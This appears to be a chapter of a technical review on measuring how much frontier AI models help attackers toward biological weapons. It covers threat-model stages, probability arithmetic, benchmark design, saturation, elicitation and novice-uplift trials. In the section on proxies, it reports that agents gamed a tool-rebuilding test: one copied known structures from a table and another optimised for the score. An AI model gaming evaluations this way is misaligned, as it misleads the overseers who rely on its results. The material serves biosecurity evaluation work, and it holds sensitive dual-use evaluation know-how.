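Putting evasion last is a problem if each stage assumes success at the ones before it, because an attacker would then reach evasion only after delivering the weapon. Failure at that point might lead to an arrest or prevent a second attack, but it could not prevent the first, so the most important detection has to happen earlier. The chain already includes some of this detection, because the paper names screening as a barrier to acquisition. An evaluator who added a separate stage for getting past screening would count the same obstacle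 twice.

Hutchins and colleagues offer a better model, listing at least one way to detect an intruder at each of their seven phases. Ackerman and colleagues point out that different production pathways require different security measures, which supports the same view. But a separate category is useful in practice because it makes evaluators write questions about concealment, which they might otherwise leave out because it isn't biology.

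The two approaches are compatible. Evaluators can define success at every stage as completing it without being stopped, and still keep a separate list of tests for help with concealment. They should not count that list as another stage. Under this definition, a laboratory trial measures only part of success, because nobody is trying to catch the participants. Their success rate reflects how hard the work is, but not the chance that a real attacker would be discovered while doing it.

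### Pathways that nobody listed

A division can have well-made stages and still omit a whole pathway, and xAI's published model is open to this criticism. Its biological threat model describes one loop, in which an attacker ideates, designs, builds, tests and learns from the results, then repeats these steps until release. xAI says that an attacker "must undergo a design process". That may fit someone developing a new weapon, but it poorly describes someone trying to reproduce a known one, which is the case Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds address. The framework gives no comparable loop for chemical weapons, although its list of critical steps covers both biological and chemical weapons.

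Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's review of 12 companies, calls xAI's steps the industry's leading practice and the only risk model published in such a framework. But it gives xAI only 31% for risk modelling. Meta scored highest, with 41%, for a process that starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could lead to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticises xAI's framework as a whole for covering a narrow range of risks.

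xAI has since published less. The August 2025 version referred to five critical steps, although it had only four main headings, with theory nested under one of them. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the headings but dropped the number. The June 2026 edition of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* still promises to identify critical steps and bottlenecks, but no longer lists them. Outsiders can therefore no longer check whether the steps cover more than one pathway.

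The gap matters for safeguards as well as for tests. Blocking one step stops an attack only if every pathway passes through that step. If some attackers can skip it, a filter there will work well only against the others, but the company's own tests will still show it working.

Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add whatever is missing, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack. Ackerman and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, and that real attackers may be more motivated to find an unusual route. Their ten experts came from intelligence, law enforcement, medicine and policy, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that they all overlooked the same thing.

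Test results usually show signs of a poorly defined stage, such as disagreement between graders or between tests, but they don't show that a pathway is missing, because nobody has written a test for it. Missing pathways don't invalidate evidence that a model helps someone complete a listed pathway, but a finding that the model gives no meaningful help applies only to the listed pathways.

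## Calculating how one stage changes the whole

When an AI model helps with one stage, the effect on the whole pathway depends on how the stages combine. Evaluators usually multiply the chances of success at each stage, which works well only under some conditions.

### The product rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 similar people attempt a pathway with four stages, and 900 complete stage A. Half of those complete stage B, which leaves 450. Of the 450, 10% complete stage C, which leaves 45, and 40% of the 45 complete stage D. So 18 of the original 1,000 finish.

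The same calculation works with probabilities. If P(B | A) stands for the success rate at B among people who completed A, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

An evaluator can then treat "A and B" as a single event and repeat the step for C, and again for D:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.018

This is the chain rule of probability. It doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each stage's probability covers only the actors who reached that stage. Anterola and colleagues can therefore describe their product of probabilities as exact. But evaluators need these conditional probabilities to use the rule, and they are much harder to obtain than separate test results for each stage.

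Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance of completing all of them, provided that stage's chance starts at 0.5 or lower. No stage's chance can exceed 1, so improving a stage that is unlikely to succeed can raise the overall chance by a much larger factor than improving one that is already likely to.

| Stage | Chance now | Largest possible gain | Chance of finishing after that gain |
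|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.11 times | 0.020 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.036 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 times | 0.180 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 0.045 |

Gains in percentage points can therefore be misleading. Raising the chance of success at stage C by ten points, from 0.1 to 0.2, doubles the chance of finishing, while the same gain at stage B, from 0.5 to 0.6, raises it by only a fifth.

Moderate help at several stages can also have a large combined effect. If a model made success at B, C and D one and a half times as likely, the chance of finishing would rise from 1.8% to about 6%. Each improvement increases the effect of the others. Doubling the chance of success at C adds 1.8 percentage points now, but would add 3.6 if success at B were already certain. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor making the same point about factories, where making one link in the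 production chain more reliable raises the value of improving the rest.

### Does help with information matter?

Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the informational stages may not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by much as long as the physical stages stay very hard. The product rule can be used to test this claim.

Suppose stages A and B are informational and stages C and D are physical. Perfect help with both A and B would slightly more than double the chance of finishing, from 1.8% to 4%. It could not raise it further, because 4% is the chance of completing both physical stages.

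Suppose instead that, without AI, the attacker has only a 10% chance at A and a 20% chance at B. The chance of finishing starts at 0.08%, and perfect help with A and B again raises it to 4%, a fiftyfold increase, although the physical stages are as hard as before. So physical barriers limit how high the final chance can go, but the size of the increase depends on how badly the attacker would have done at the informational stages without AI. Whether a 4% chance is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would cause.

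In one passage, Anterola and colleagues treat gains at "saturated" informational stages as leaving the overall chance unchanged. That would be true if attackers were already almost certain to pass those stages without AI. But in their tables, "saturated" means that AI models have nearly reached the top score on the available tests. A model can answer every planning question correctly while a novice without it still plans badly, and in that case the model's help makes a large difference. Their proposed warning level also measures uplift as a ratio, such as a doubling, and under their formula, doubling the chance of passing an informational stage doubles the product.

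### Alternative routes and repeated attempts

When a stage has several possible routes, the easiest way to find its chance of success is to subtract the chance that all of them fail from 1. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so at least one works 19% of the time. If stage C had two such routes, the chance of finishing would rise from 1.8% to 3.4%.

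This assumes that the attacker can try both routes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add a "CHOICE" gate for cases where taking one route rules out the others, for instance because a second attempt would risk exposure. The attacker then has only the 10% chance of whichever route they pick. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, a thief can learn a PIN by stealing a notebook, which has a 7% chance of success, or by completing two technical steps, which have chances of 95% and 1%. A thief who takes only the more likely route succeeds 7% of the time, compared with about 7.9% for one who can try both.

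Routes that share a stage do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose two routes both begin with the same step, which succeeds 20% of the time, and each then has its own step that succeeds half the time. Each route works 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one works is 15%, because a failure at the shared step ends both. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps separately before combining routes. They acknowledge that such models normally include a "leak" term to allow for unlisted routes, which they set to zero for simplicity.

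If each of k independent attempts at a stage has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Five attempts at 0.1 give 0.41. At stage C, this would raise the overall chance of success from 1.8% to about 7.4%. An AI model could produce such a gain by making attempts quicker or cheaper, even if no single attempt became more likely to succeed.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when people's chances differ and the evaluator uses their average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts by language models, applies the formula to each problem and then averages the results. Suppose half of a group has a 20% chance on each attempt and the other half has none. Using their average of 10%, the formula predicts that 41% will have succeeded after five attempts, but the true figure is 34%, because more attempts don't help the second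 half. If people's chances were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, nine attempts would leave 10% of them without a success, while using the average of 50% would predict 0.2%.

Real attempts aren't independent either. An attacker may learn from a failure and do better on the next attempt, or may run out of money or get caught and be unable to try again.

### Why evaluators cannot multiply separate test results

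Suppose half of a group of attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the rest pass each stage only 10% of the time. The skilled half complete both stages 81% of the time and the others 1%, so the group's average success rate is 41%. An evaluator who tests each stage separately on a cross-section of the group will find a 50% success rate for each, and multiplying the two will give only 25%.

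The chain rule still works here. Nine in ten of the people who pass the first stage are skilled, so the group that passes has an 82% success rate at the second stage, and the chance of passing both stages is 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. The evaluator's mistake was to use the whole group's 50% rate for the second stage. This error grows as stages are added. With four stages of this kind, multiplying the averages gives about 6%, while the true figure is about 33%.

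Correlation can also lower the share of people who complete both stages. If half the group were good at the first stage and bad at the second, and the other half the reverse, only 9% would complete both. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes how separate teams writing backup software tend to find the same cases difficult, so their programs often fail together, but failures can also be negatively correlated. The paper describes independence as possible but probably unlikely.

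*Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, shows how large the error can be. One model, Opus, succeeded on both of two attempts at a task 32.7% of the time. Multiplying the rates for four such pairs would predict eight successes in a row about 1% of the time, but the observed rate was 24%, because Opus passed six of the 25 tasks on every attempt and failed eight others every time. Task difficulty had the same effect here as the attacker's skill in the earlier example. Another model, Gemini, passed no task all eight times, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction.

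One remedy is to calculate separately for each type of attacker. Murray and colleagues' model can include skill as a common cause of success at several stages, although their cyberattack example omits it. Anterola and colleagues take this approach for biology, but say it is unsettled whether it captures the dependence between stages. A broad category such as "novice" could include both halves of the group in the example above, in which case the original problem remains.

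Conditioning on success has a subtler weakness, because success varies in quality. Suppose half of the people who pass stage A do it well and have an 80% chance at stage B, while the other half barely pass and have a 20% chance. An AI model that turned every bare pass into a good one would leave the success rate at A unchanged and raise the rate at B from 50% to 80%. A test of stage A alone would show no uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its own models miss such effects because they record each step only as a success or a failure. In a related example from the paper, if analysts set the chance of successful reconnaissance, an early step in a cyberattack, at 100%, the total will include AI help with reconnaissance only if they raise the chance of success at some later step.

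Errors in the estimates multiply too. If four stage estimates are each double the correct value, their product is 16 times the correct value. An expert who overrates attackers at one stage may well overrate them at the next. To preserve this pattern, Murray and colleagues run thousands of simulations, each using values from a single expert.

### Weakest links, time and cost

In a weakest-link model, the hardest stage alone determines who can complete the pathway. Suppose four stages require skill levels of 2, 5, 9 and 4 on a ten-point scale, so only someone at level 9 or above can finish. An AI model that lowered the second requirement from 5 to 1 would not change who can finish, but one that lowered the third from 9 to 6 would let anyone at level 6 or above finish.

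Multiplying the stage success rates and taking the lowest one rest on different assumptions about how success at one stage correlates with success at another. Suppose separate tests on a cross-section of people give success rates of 90%, 50%, 10% and 40% for four stages. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, 1.8% of people can complete all four. If everyone who can manage the hardest stage can also manage the easier ones, the figure is 10%, which is the maximum because everyone who finishes must pass the hardest stage. If everyone who can do the third stage fails the fourth, the figure is zero. The separate tests alone therefore show only that the figure is between zero and 10%.

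The term "weakest link" is confusing because people also use it for models that multiply the values of the steps, where improving an easy step still helps. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces "weak-link" models in economics to one such model, Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Anterola and colleagues also call their reasoning a weakest-link argument, although their formula is a product.

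Time and money don't multiply. Schneier's rule for costs is one of several that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues set out for attack trees.

| What the analyst calculates | Stages that are all needed | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the likeliest attack | Multiply | Take the highest |
| Cost, or time when stages follow one another | Add | Take the lowest |
| Time when stages run side by side | Take the longest | Take the shortest |
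| Skill required | Take the highest | Take the lowest |

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses the same rules for cost, time and skill, but gives the attacker and the defender separate values. Applying these rules from the bottom of a tree upward can give the wrong result when one action meets two requirements. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, a single action costing 2 meets both requirements of an attack, but this method counts it twice and gives a cost of 4.

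Multiplying the stages' success probabilities fits when each stage can fail by chance and a failure ends the attempt. A weakest-link model fits when one fixed quality, such as skill, determines success at every stage. Adding the stages' times or costs fits when a persistent attacker will eventually get through every stage.

These models can point to different bottlenecks. A stage that almost everyone passes may still take most of the time, so help with it could save the most time but would barely raise the chance of success. Murray and colleagues chose probabilities partly because a cost model has to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit. They concede that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

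Attackers often use saved time to make extra attempts. Suppose an attacker has 60 weeks for a stage, and each attempt takes 30 weeks and has a 10% chance of success. Two attempts give a 19% chance of at least one success. If AI halved the time per attempt, the attacker could make four, and the chance would rise to 34%. An evaluator who measured only the success rate of a single attempt would report no uplift.

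### Attackers choose their route

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) multiplied stage probabilities on a large scale in its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. DHS commissioned a review from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. In 2008, the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its flaws.

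The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts from an initial event and branches at each later one according to what might happen next. The tree had 17 stages, 12 of which were choices by the attacker, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review. Experts gave each option a probability, and the computer multiplied the probabilities along each path. DHS had based the method on studies of nuclear reactor safety, where it makes sense because equipment doesn't choose when to fail. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses and change their plans when defenders fix them. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

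Suppose an attacker can take route X, which succeeds 30% of the time, or route Y, which succeeds 10% of the time. If experts think the attacker is equally likely to take either, the expected success rate is 20%. An attacker who knows the odds will take X and succeed 30% of the time. If an AI model raises Y to 25%, the expected success rate under the experts' fixed weights would rise from 20% to 27.5%, but the informed attacker would still take X and gain nothing. If defenders then cut X to 5%, the attacker would switch to Y, and the AI model's help would raise their chance of success from 10% to 25%. Fixed weights can therefore overstate the uplift from AI as well as understate the danger.

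Committee members put the objection more strongly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that multiplying many small probabilities would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant in advance. This is persuasive for any single scenario but less so for the total, because the probabilities of all the options an attacker might choose add up to 1, and DHS combined the scenarios for each agent. The more lasting problem is that an average over an attacker's options, weighted by guessed probabilities, will usually be lower than the result of the option a capable attacker would pick.

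The committee did not reject event trees. It recommended using other models alongside them, and the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three:

- A decision tree leaves the outcome of each action to chance, but assumes that the attacker makes whichever choice does the most expected damage.
- A defender-attacker-defender model has three moves. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the harm with whatever it has already bought.
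- A game-theoretic model calculates both sides' choices together and allows for uncertainty about the consequences.

The same chapter suggests red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. Red teaming is a fairly cheap way to find what defenders have overlooked, but it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between defences. The committee also wanted a simpler tree. For example, it proposed dropping the stage for repeated attacks, because all the assumptions and values would change after a first attack.

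DHS replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 edition would not have altered the committee's judgement.

A weakness of the recommended models is that they assume the attacker knows which option is best. The National Academies describe the defender-attacker-defender model as very conservative, since defenders who use it prepare for the worst possible attack. Real attackers misjudge their chances and may have aims other than causing the most deaths. The product rule also still applies to the stages of a route once the attacker has chosen it, because whether each stage succeeds is still partly a matter of chance.

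AI could also reduce an attacker's ignorance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that AI may help someone plan an attack or decide on the next step. In the example with two routes, an attacker who chose at random would succeed 20% of the time. A model that only identified the better route would raise this to 30%, but tests of the individual stages would show no improvement.

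## Testing single stages

The product rule requires a success rate for each stage, measured among people who reached that stage. Stage tests rarely measure this rate. Most measure a proxy, such as the share of difficult questions a model answers correctly, and evaluators have to judge how closely the proxy reflects success at the stage.

### How evaluators build a stage test

Suppose a stage consists of getting an experiment to work. Evaluators choose a harmless task that draws on the same ability, such as working out why someone else's ordinary experiment failed. They then supply what an attacker would already have by that point, in this case a written account of what the scientist did and saw. This makes the test quick and safe, but the written account removes part of the difficulty, because in a real laboratory someone has to notice that the experiment has failed and decide which details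 matter.

Next, the evaluators ask specialists to attempt the same task, because a score of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how experts score. To elicit the model's best work, they also have to decide how long it may run, what software it can use and how many attempts it gets. Finally, they score the answers. A fixed answer key takes little effort to apply and gives consistent results, while open answers need expert graders or a second model that applies a marking guide.

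### Question sets and troubleshooting

Companies rely heavily on question sets with automatic marking. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documents it examined. They are the only kind of test whose results evaluators can easily compare across companies and over time.

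The best-known test of a single stage is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question gives a model between four and ten statements, and the model has to identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

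Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, and o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

The all-or-nothing marking exaggerates these differences. If every question had five statements and someone judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, they would get 22% (0.74^5) of the questions right. At 88% per statement, they would get 53% right. A score more than twice the experts' could therefore come from a much smaller advantage on each statement.

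GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 60% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and calculation. Experts averaged 32.5%. The model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above its predecessor. That test covers subjects that only a handful of specialists know and requires short written answers, so a model cannot pass by recognising a plausible option. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's question sets.

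### Agents that use or rebuild biological software

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, running software and using the results to choose the next step. Specialised biological software normally takes expertise to use, so an agent that could run it might remove a barrier for people without that expertise.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND tested seven models on the beginning of this process. They first asked which tool suits a given function, and many models scored at or near 80%. Every model did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario, including those that almost never refused. The researchers then had agents carry out simple tasks with two tools. The agents could operate both, but most did not succeed every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes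 while working unsupervised.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks, but not reliably. An expert might therefore struggle to predict what an agent needs to know, which casts some doubt on the assumption that trained people will always get more out of a model than untrained people.

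Some developers withhold their tools' code to prevent misuse, but that protection weakens if an agent can rebuild a tool from its published description. AISI and SecureBio therefore tested whether agents could do this (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave each agent training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. A separate system then scored each agent's version as a percentage of the original tool's score.

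The table gives each agent's average over three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecule designer | Protein-sequence designer | Protein-structure generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that agents can rebuild selected functions of some tools, but that no agent clearly reproduced the structure generator, the most complex of the three. The evaluators supplied the data, which a real developer might also withhold, so the test does not cover the whole task of copying a closed tool.

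SecureBio's agent tests also include a category related to the screening of DNA orders.

### Prediction and new methods

Question sets have known answers, so they are a poor guide to whether a model could help with work that nobody has done before. OpenAI is exploring two ways to test this, and Turner (2026) reproduces the company's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

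In Bio-Probe, a model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But with only 21 results, each one would shift the score by almost five percentage points if OpenAI counted correct predictions.

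EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI measures how well the method predicts results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately, so an accurate copy of a familiar method would do well only on prediction.

Both tests measure general scientific abilities that could matter at several stages of a pathway to a novel weapon, so neither fits neatly into a list of stages. OpenAI presents both as exploratory.

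The company also tested ideation more directly by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used open-ended prompts like those of an attacker without specialist knowledge, and reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Two experts can explore a model in more depth than a question set allows, but another pair might have asked different questions and reached a different conclusion.

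### The model's score and its user's score

Most of these tests examine a model on its own. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and elsewhere, tested what novices could do with a model. They used eight sets of tasks, all of which could be done on a computer.

Ten people, mostly without a science background, answered the written questions, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus AI models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer coding tasks, each under only one of the two conditions. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

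The paper's headline result is that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain. The controls gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the figure Zhang and colleagues report. At the lower end of their 95% confidence interval, the odds ratio is 2.63, which would take accuracy from 5% to about 12%.

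The best model working alone often outscored novices who had help from several models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 25.3%, the experts 32.5% and a model alone 49.2%. An evaluator who tested only the model would therefore report performance well above expert level, even though the novices using models scored below the experts.

The novices seem to have lost accuracy by overriding good answers from the AI models. About 83% of those with AI models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, because nearly 90% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

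Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the clearest exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended tasks. But a few participants found some of the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. The novices also had up to four hours and a web browser, and the models had neither. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices improve on what a model does alone.

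Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% to 22.2%). This comparison also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

For purely written work, a model's own score is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could get, since the attacker can paste in the question and accept the answer. Novices may also learn to do this quickly, which would shrink the gap that Zhang and colleagues found even if the models didn't improve. When a person has to act on the advice, the model's score leaves out everything that might go wrong between the answer and the result. The score doesn't measure uplift in either case, because it includes no baseline.

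### Saturation

A test is saturated when so many models score near the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. In the AISI and SecureBio study, the molecule designer test was saturated. Every agent averaged between 99% and 102% of the original's score, whether it had the full paper or only the abstract. Giving agents the full paper raised the average score on the protein-sequence designer by 7.7 points but made almost no difference on the molecule designer. The agents had no room to improve on the molecule designer, so this result does not show that the paper was useless for that task.

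Part of a test can also be saturated while the total score still seems to have room to rise. Suppose a set has 100 questions. Every recent model answers 70 of them correctly, and none gets credit for another ten because the answer key is wrong. If the last model answered five of the remaining 20 correctly and a new model answers 15, the score on the questions that still distinguish models has tripled, but the total has risen only from 75% to 85%.

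Ellison and colleagues looked for this pattern with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which specialists think are more relevant to real-world risk. An evaluator who looked only at the total score could therefore wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

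A comparison with experts can stop being useful before the test itself does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a score of 54% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but models had already outscored most experts in 2025. By April 2026, SecureBio had reported that another pre-release model exceeded every expert score on its question sets. So many models now outscore the experts that the comparison no longer helps anyone decide whether a new model is more dangerous.

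### Coverage that clusters on information

In the six-stage chain that Anterola and colleagues use, information is the main barrier at only one stage, ideation. Yet all eight task sets that Zhang and colleagues used are digital, and so are SecureBio's four question sets and three agent tests. Some of the questions concern practical laboratory work, but the model answers them in writing.

Evaluators can find untested stages by listing their tests beside the stages of the threat model. Untested stages are much harder to see in a combined score, such as SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on several benchmarks as one number. Suppose six of eight tests measure knowledge and two measure something closer to physical work. If a new model gains 20 points on each of the six and nothing on the other two, its average rises by 15 points, although the hardest stages are no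 easier than before.

Tests can leave gaps even within the informational stages. Models from mid-2025 did very well on troubleshooting questions, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that they frequently gave wrong advice to participants in Active Site's laboratory trial. This suggests that the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only problem. A confused beginner may not know which details to mention, unlike the specialists who write test questions.

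### Weak elicitation

Test conditions can change a score as much as the choice of model does. In a smaller experiment, Muthupandiyan and colleagues changed the agents' harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. Kimi K3 reached 71.9% of the protein-sequence designer's performance with one harness and 0% with another, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. Changing the harness moved the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by no more than 1.6 points. The team tested each combination of model and harness only once, but a drop to 0% is hard to attribute to a difference in biological ability.

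Repeated attempts can vary just as widely. With the full paper on the structure generator, Claude Opus 5 scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% on three attempts. An evaluator who stopped after one attempt could have reported near-total failure or substantial progress. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore emphasise the best attempt, since someone trying to copy a tool would keep the best version.

A test can also allow too little time for anyone to succeed. When the team ran the structure generator's original training code under the agents' conditions, it also scored 0%, although the team did not adapt the code to the smaller budget. Kimi K3's six zeros on that tool may therefore reflect the 12-hour limit more than the agent's ability. The protein-sequence designer's original code scored 89% in the same check, so low scores on that tool are more informative about an agent's ability.

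In September 2026, outside reviewers raised a related objection to a computational design task, one of Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had told the participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and an hour of a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250.

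Price is a crude way to compare a model with a scientist, because the model can read in seconds what would take the scientist an afternoon. The reviewers also proposed a better check, which is to give the model larger budgets and publish how its score changes. The original budget was adequate if the score levels off, but if it keeps rising, the original score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

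Refusals also distort scores, but this is easier to spot. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they decline risky tasks. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right. Counting refusals as failures gives 48%, and ignoring them gives 80%. The model's true ability may differ from both figures, because it might have gotten some of the refused questions right, but a smaller share of them if they were harder.

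Comparing models fairly can conflict with eliciting their full capabilities. SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings, so that differences in scores reflect the models rather than the test conditions. Kimi K3's results suggest that the same set-up can suit one model and severely impair another's performance. A developer deciding whether its model is dangerous should use the set-up that produces that model's best performance, even if the score is then not comparable with a competitor's.

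### Proxies that drift from the stage

A proxy becomes a worse measure of its stage when models find ways to score well that would not help with that stage. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the structure generator's score by returning entries from a table of known structures instead of building a generator. Between 86% and 98% of its results were nearly identical to structures already in a public database. The main score did not reflect this, but the researchers found it because they had also compared each result with the database.

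Claude Opus 5's best attempts on the same tool reached about 60% of the original's score, but they had a less obvious problem. Almost none of their structures contained sheets, one of the main structural elements of natural proteins, while 98 of the original tool's 100 structures did. The agent may have found a type of structure that passes the scoring check easily. Scores above 100% are another warning sign. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think Claude Opus 5 optimised harder for the one number they were measuring, not that it built a better protein-sequence designer than its inventors did.

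Giving participants too much material can also change what a task tests. In their longest virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper. Participants without AI models scored 58.2%, slightly higher than the 53.4% scored by those with them. The researchers think supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading comprehension exercise, which would leave the models less to contribute. They had also omitted a required part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so supplying the paper may not fully explain the result. When a control group does this well on a task meant for experts, evaluators should check what materials they supplied before concluding that AI gives no uplift.

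Memory is the hardest influence to rule out. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used another AI model to search the agents' transcripts for details that were not in the supplied material. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts on the protein-sequence designer, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, but only seven of the 48 attempts on the other two. They also found little exact overlap between the agents' code and the originals. However, an agent can remember how a tool works without reproducing its code word for word, so the researchers could not determine how much memory contributed to the scores.

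## Testing longer sequences end to end

An end-to-end test joins several stages and lets errors carry forward from one to the next, unlike a test of a single stage. Evaluators must not carry out the harmful act itself, so "end to end" means from the start to the finish of a safer sequence, which is always shorter than the whole pathway.

| Test | What it joins | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
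| A complete plan written by people | Choosing an approach, ordering the steps, foreseeing problems | Obtaining materials, hands-on work, learning from a failed step |
| A long written task done by a model alone | Designing a workflow and writing the procedures for it | The same, plus any mistakes a human user would make |
| A simulated laboratory workflow | Designing an experiment, operating instruments, recovering from errors, interpreting results | Physical handling, and any problem missing from the simulation |
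| A harmless laboratory sequence | Physical steps that each depend on the one before | Choosing the goal, obtaining materials, everything specific to a weapon |

Tests labeled "end to end" sometimes cover a short part of the sequence. Anthropic describes two of its automated evaluations as end-to-end, but both test only the acquisition of a pathogen.

### The first planning trials

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. Participants worked through a separate task for each of OpenAI's five stages, and graders marked their answers on ten-point scales. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the tasks were separate, the trial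 was closer to five stage tests in a row than to a test of one continuous plan.

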